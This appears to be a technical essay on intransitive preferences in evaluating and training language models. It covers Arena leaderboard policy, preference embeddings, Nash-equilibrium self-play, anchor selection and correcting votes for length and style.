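|---|---|
| 15 June 2025 | Arena lists retired models publicly |
| 1 July 2025 | Arena promises to share every vote behind the public leaderboard |
| 23 July 2025 | Votes on rarely sampled match-ups count for more |
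| 18 September 2025 | A model tested privately before release has a "preliminary" score until it gets enough new votes |
| By 30 April 2026 | A company that lists a model before its release must confirm that the public will get the identical model |
| 12 May 2026 | Scores correct for two biases in votes from ordinary chats that Arena turns into comparisons |

The biases in the last row favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

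New votes help most if they replace the old ones. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 1,000 private ones, an 11-point lead due to luck shrinks to about 4 points, whereas using only the new votes removes it.

Arena did not adopt the critics' two strongest proposals, to publish every private score and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Its current policy still allows several private variants and does not specify a maximum. If a company tested 27 equally good variants, the top score would exceed their true level by an average of 2.00 standard deviations of the random error in scores. With three variants, the average excess would be 0.85.

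The Arena case therefore involves some selection on noise, though probably a modest amount. The customised Llama 4 entry suggests that selecting for what voters like mattered more, but nobody has measured how much of the entry's appeal was an artifact.

### What would establish a cycle

Neither case provides evidence of a cycle, and Arena's scores can't represent one. For ChatGPT, one possible cycle is that users prefer HH to GG, GPT-5 to HH, and GG to GPT-5. But OpenAI reported only that users liked HH, and the blind tests compared GPT-5 with a later version of GPT-4o.

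To establish the cycle, OpenAI would have to compare all three pairs directly during the same period, with the same mix of users and prompts, and with names hidden and positions randomized. If each winner took 52.7% of decisive votes, as GPT-4o did in Surge AI's comparison, each pair would need about 1,400 decisive votes to put the result two standard errors from 50%.

Testing all 27 of Meta's variants this way would mean comparing 351 pairs and collecting nearly half a million votes. The variants also form 2,925 sets of three, so some cycles would probably appear by chance, and Meta would have to confirm them with new votes. Arena can't supply this data because its current rules require every comparison to include at least one public model, so it never compares two private variants directly.

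A company could also find out whether opinions change with use by randomly assigning people to GG, HH or GPT-5 for a month and having them compare all three pairs blind at the start and the end. If HH beat GG at the start but lost to it at the end, the short test was a poor guide to lasting preferences. If the same three majorities formed a cycle both times, a month of use did not remove the cycle.

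## Methods that allow for cycles and better comparisons

Developers can deal with cycles by using a preference model that can represent them, or by training a language model towards a mix of answers that nothing beats. Neither method stops judges from rewarding length or flattery. Correcting votes for style can remove a known artifact, but it still gives each variant a single score, so it can't represent cycles. It is still standard to assume that preferences are transitive. For example, the October 2026 tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) begins its account of choice with complete and transitive preferences, and then adds noise.

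### Models with more than one number per option

The most direct way to allow cycles is to train a model that takes two answers together as input and predicts which one people will prefer. Such a model can learn any win rate for any pair. But comparing ten answers with each other means running it on 45 pairs, and the prediction can change when the two answers swap places.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a cheaper method, the general preference embedding. It reads each answer once and describes it with one or more pairs of numbers, (x, y). With one pair, the log-odds that A beats B are

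x(A)·y(B) − y(A)·x(B)

With more pairs, the model adds one such term for each. Swapping A and B only reverses the sign, so the two win rates always add up to 100%. If y is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes x(A) − x(B), which is Bradley-Terry. Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed a model of the same form in 2016 for predicting matches. In their blade-chest model, x is a player's "blade", or strengths, and y is the player's "chest", or weaknesses.

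One pair of numbers per variant is enough to reproduce the running example. Let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 1.39) and C be (−0.29, −0.41). The log-odds for A over B are then 1.39, which is a probability of 80%. The log-odds for B over C and for C over A are both about 0.41, which is a probability of 60%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the embedding on artificial cycles. They made these from answers already rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, using a different quality to decide each comparison in a cycle. The embedding predicted every comparison correctly in all four data sets, while Bradley-Terry scored between 50% and 63%. Bradley-Terry could have scored at most 67%, because a model that gives each answer a single score can get only two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle right. The test shows that the embedding can represent cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's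 preferences contain them.

### Adding a cyclic term to a reward

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine an ordinary reward with an embedding:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + the embedding's term for A and B

They add a reward because an embedding alone can have trouble representing a Condorcet winner that beats every answer in a cycle. When the embedding is one pair of numbers, each answer is a direction on a clock face and beats the answers less than half a turn ahead of it. The answers in a cycle extend all the way round, so no other answer can beat them all. Adding a reward solves this because a good enough answer's reward can outweigh the embedding's term.

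Two pairs of numbers can also solve this problem, one for the cycle and one for the winner. Huang and colleagues argue that no fixed number of pairs works for every cycle, but their proof fixes the positions of the cycle's members in advance. Their own two-pair construction handles the same cycle.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the best version of each of the three models picks the better answer on the RewardBench and RewardBench 2 tests.

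| Test | Model trained to judge | Trained by | Bradley-Terry | Embedding | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
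| RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The embedding's largest gain, 7.4 points, shrank to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues retrained both models on the same data, mostly because their Bradley-Terry model was much better than the original one. The hybrid adds about another point, which is roughly how much its score changes when they alter details of its design. Removing one component at a time changed its RewardBench 2 average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points.

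These gains also don't show that the hybrid has found cycles in people's preferences. Modeling cycles isn't necessary on a benchmark with accepted right answers, and the trained hybrid's embedding also carried some ordinary ranking information. On Arena's votes, as an earlier section described, allowing for intransitivity barely improved predictions.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, a model that no other model beats more than half the time. For each prompt, the equilibrium model's distribution over possible answers is a maximal lottery. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that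 if no two answers tie, the equilibrium uses only answers in the top cycle.

In the running example, the order of the fitted scores depended on which pairs had the most votes, a problem that has little to do with training. The method also addresses this problem, because a preference model that takes both answers as input estimates each pair's win rate separately. With enough data and a flexible enough model, uneven sampling doesn't distort these estimates.

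Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) is one way to look for the equilibrium. Its update is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(η × its win rate against the current model)

where η sets the size of the step. Huang and colleagues describe how this works in practice. The program samples several answers to each prompt (five in their experiments) and uses the preference model to estimate each one's win rate against the others. It then trains the language model to change the log-probability of each answer by η × (win rate − 50%).

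Suppose a model gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and η is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the update | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Win rate against the current model | 56.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Probability after the update | 35.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| Equilibrium | 20% | 20% | 60% |

A's probability rises even though its equilibrium probability is only 20%. The update raises the probability of whatever does well against the current model, and A does well because B is still common.

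### Why the average converges and the current model doesn't

Let p be the current model's probabilities and q the equilibrium's. A standard measure of the distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = the sum over answers of q · ln(q/p)

Let x be an answer's win rate against the current model minus ½. The effect of one update on D follows in four steps:

1. The update adds η·x − ln Z to the log-probability of each answer. Z is the average of e^(η·x) under p, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
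2. D therefore changes by ln Z − η × (the average of x under q).
3. The average of x under q is the equilibrium's win rate against the current model, minus ½. In the running example every answer wins exactly half its comparisons with the equilibrium, so this average is zero.
4. The average of x under p is also zero, because a model wins half its comparisons with itself. The exponential function curves upwards, so Z is above 1 unless all the answers do equally well.

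Each update thus takes the model slightly further from the equilibrium. In the example, D rises from 0.1484 to 0.1499. The model circles the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance when the steps are small and spirals outwards when they are larger.

The average of all the models so far behaves differently. If some answer kept beating that average, its win rates against the successive models would average more than 50%. Its probability would keep growing, but it can't exceed 100%. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives, for three answers that start out equally likely,

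win rate of any answer against the average − ½ ≤ ln 3/(ηT) + η/8

With the best choice of η, no answer can beat the average more than 52.3% of the time after 1,000 rounds, or 50.7% after 10,000.

But to use the average, a company would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each answer. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls the cost of storing and running them all prohibitive. Developers want the last iterate, the model they have when training stops, to be close to the equilibrium.

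### Making the last iterate converge

Munos and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. It adds a penalty, τ, for moving away from the original model, and changes the opponent. Instead of playing against itself, the current model plays against a blend of itself and the original. Each update starts from this blend:

1. Raise the current probability of each answer to the power 1 − ητ, multiply it by the original probability to the power ητ, and rescale.
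2. Multiply the result by e^(η × the answer's win rate against the blend), and rescale again.

The pull towards the original model damps the cycling, much as mutations do in Brandl and Brandt's urn. If the step size shrinks at the right rate, then after T updates the distance D from the last model to the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The penalty also moves the equilibrium. If the original model gives A, B and C equally often, a penalty of τ = 0.1 changes the target from 20%, 20% and 60% to about 39%, 17% and 44%. With τ = 0.01, the target is 22%, 18% and 60%, close to the maximal lottery, but the same guarantee requires 100 times as many updates.

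Extragradient methods, which include EGPO, make a trial update, measure the win rates against the resulting model, then go back and use those win rates for the real update. If A is about to become more common, the trial win rates already reflect C's advantage, so the model changes direction earlier. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the last iterate of a simple self-play method also converges, but finds a possible stability problem. To address this, it proposes Nash Prox, which runs the self-play updates within a series of more stable subproblems, each with a penalty for moving too far from a recent model. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a more general reduction that turns average-iterate convergence into last-iterate convergence.

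### Results of equilibrium training

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and compared them using PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the judge. The best Nash-MD model, which used a blend with a weight of 0.125 on the original model, beat a model trained by ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time and also beat the 12 other models in the comparison. Plain self-play lost to RLHF, 48.9% to 51.1%. Munos and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison of the approaches, because the reward model and the preference model could differ in quality.

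Huang and colleagues ran three rounds of self-play on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the model's final length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The original model scored 33.1%.

| Source of preferences | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Embedding | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| Hybrid | 43.0% | 40.6% |
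| Hybrid with changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% |

In the last row, the weight on the reward falls over time while the weight on the embedding rises. By the paper's formula, the weights are 2 and 0 in the first round, 1.7 and 0.3 in the second, and 1.6 and 0.4 in the third. The best results came from training that gave the cyclic term little weight. The opposite schedule lowered the 41.9% to 38.7%. The hybrid may still be a better source of preferences than Bradley-Terry, but these results are weak evidence that cycles are the reason.

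Results on other tests were mixed. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the full method scored 46.8% with the Gemma-based preferences, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. On MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations, the same method with Llama-based preferences scored 7.9 out of 10, below the original model's 8.1. All these results come from AI judges, although the AlpacaEval judge agreed with a human annotator 88% of the time on a sample of 500 pairs.

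The theory also gives little support for such short training. Huang and colleagues prove that the average of the models converges at a rate of 1/√T, but they tested the last model after three rounds.

### What an equilibrium doesn't guarantee

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask which payoffs give an equilibrium good properties. To find a Condorcet winner, a preference model only has to identify which answer the majority prefers in each pair and treat an answer as evenly matched with itself, even if all its other percentages are wrong.

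Staying inside the top cycle also requires that the predicted win rates of A over B and of B over A add up to 100%. Several preference models in use don't ensure this, because their predictions depend on the order of the answers. A developer can enforce it by running both orders and averaging, and the embedding has this property automatically.

The most serious limit of equilibrium training is that it can ignore minorities. It preserves variety when majorities cycle, but not when a majority, however small, has a clear favourite. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium gives that answer every time. Some researchers would prefer a model that gives the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences alone can guarantee a unique equilibrium with such proportions, even if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry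 perfectly. Their proof assumes that the payoff doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, and it doesn't cover games with a penalty like Nash-MD's.

The equilibrium also reflects every artifact in the pairwise comparisons. In the earlier example, where the longest answer was the worst but beat both others, the equilibrium would be to give that answer every time.

### Round robins and Swiss pairing

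The other methods change which models are compared with each other. Xu and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's single baseline with a round robin and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The Kendall correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models, that is equivalent to having about 13 of the 190 pairs in a different order from Arena's, instead of 17.

They also propose Swim, a method that needs fewer comparisons. It is modelled on Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. Swim adds models to the ranking one at a time, and each new model faces a number of opponents that grows only with the logarithm of the number already ranked. Ranking twenty models takes roughly 65 pairings instead of 190. Both methods reduce the influence of any one opponent, but they still produce one score per model.

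### Choosing an anchor

When a full round robin requires too many comparisons, evaluators compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 possible anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, with five AI judges and over 860,000 comparisons. The best anchors were models in the middle of the ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the round robin's when Gemma 3 27B was the anchor, and 0.82 when the anchor was o3, the strongest model.

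A very strong anchor wastes comparisons. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. For a typical pair of models, only 45% of prompts produced different verdicts against o3, compared with 61% against o3 Mini, the best anchor. Separating two models takes 617 prompts with different verdicts if one model does better on 55% of them. That requires about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and nearly 1,400 with o3, so the benchmark's 750 prompts are too few either way.

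The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst anchor to the best raised the correlation with Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while switching from the worst judge to the best in a full round robin raised it by 0.18. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding anchors when there are only two or three models, and otherwise testing a candidate anchor on a small sample first. Ten prompts were usually enough to identify the worst anchors.

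The same reasoning applies to developers who track successive versions against an outside model. Under Bradley-Terry, if the outside model beats two similar versions 90% of the time, telling them apart takes about 2.8 times as many votes as it would if the outside model were evenly matched with them. With a panel of anchors, developers do not have to replace the outside model whenever their product improves. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, uses 20 fixed anchors whose win rates run from about 2% to 96% in steps of roughly five points. Any new system is therefore likely to face some anchors near its own level, and its score stays comparable with earlier scores until the maintainers change the anchors.

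### Old incumbents and near-copies

Testing a challenger against earlier incumbents addresses both cycles and drift. In the running example, suppose that a challenger must beat the last two incumbents. C replaces A as before. B then beats C but loses to A, so it fails, and A fails because it loses to C. The rule stops the endless replacement, but C remains only because of the order in which the variants arrived, not because it is a better choice than A or B.

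A developer with many old versions doesn't need to test the newest one against all of them. After 50 replacements, comparing the newest version with those 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps back takes only six tests. It is safer to treat a failed test as a warning than to require the new version to pass all six. If a real improvement has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes all six only 53% of the time.

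Direct votes between near-copies address a different problem, the error from inferring a close result from each variant's results against other opponents. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, direct votes roughly halved this error. They suit a decision on one replacement, while comparison with an anchor or an old incumbent is a better check on total progress.

### Correcting for style

Style correction adds measured features to the Bradley-Terry model:

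log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + b × (A's length − B's length)

The model can include similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. The fitting program estimates b together with the scores, and the leaderboard then ranks variants by s alone.

The method depends on lengths that vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, and judges give length a weight of b = 0.5 per unit:

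| B's extra length | B's win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 units | 38% |
| 2 units | 62% |
| 4 units | 82% |

If B's answers were always two units longer, the only result would be the 62%, and the program couldn't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. With all three rows, it can estimate the effect of length and predict that A would win at equal length.

Correcting for length can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues trained language models on preferences from their embedding and from a Bradley-Terry model, then compared the two on AlpacaEval in 12 settings. The embedding led to a higher raw win rate in all 12, but a lower one in 10 after adjustment for length. In one setting, where the embedding led to answers that were 17% longer, the adjustment reduced its win rate from 45.6% to 36.1% and Bradley-Terry's from 42.1% to 40.0%. A preference model that can represent cycles can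 therefore make length bias worse.

The correction covers only the features that someone thought to measure. Selection based on length-adjusted scores can still favour flattery or false confidence. The correction can also remove real value when the extra length is useful. A developer who also wants to allow for cycles could add style terms to the hybrid model.

### Measuring longer-term benefit

No adjustment to immediate votes can detect harm that appears only later. Detecting such harm requires randomly assigning people to variants and measuring an outcome other than approval, such as whether they solved their problem or how they feel a month later.

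Such trials need many people, because the variant is only one of many influences on how someone's month goes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two variants, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group. A large company could run such a trial for a major release, but hardly for every small update. It could then check whether the variants that win immediate votes also do better after a month, and so learn how far to trust the votes it relies on between major releases.
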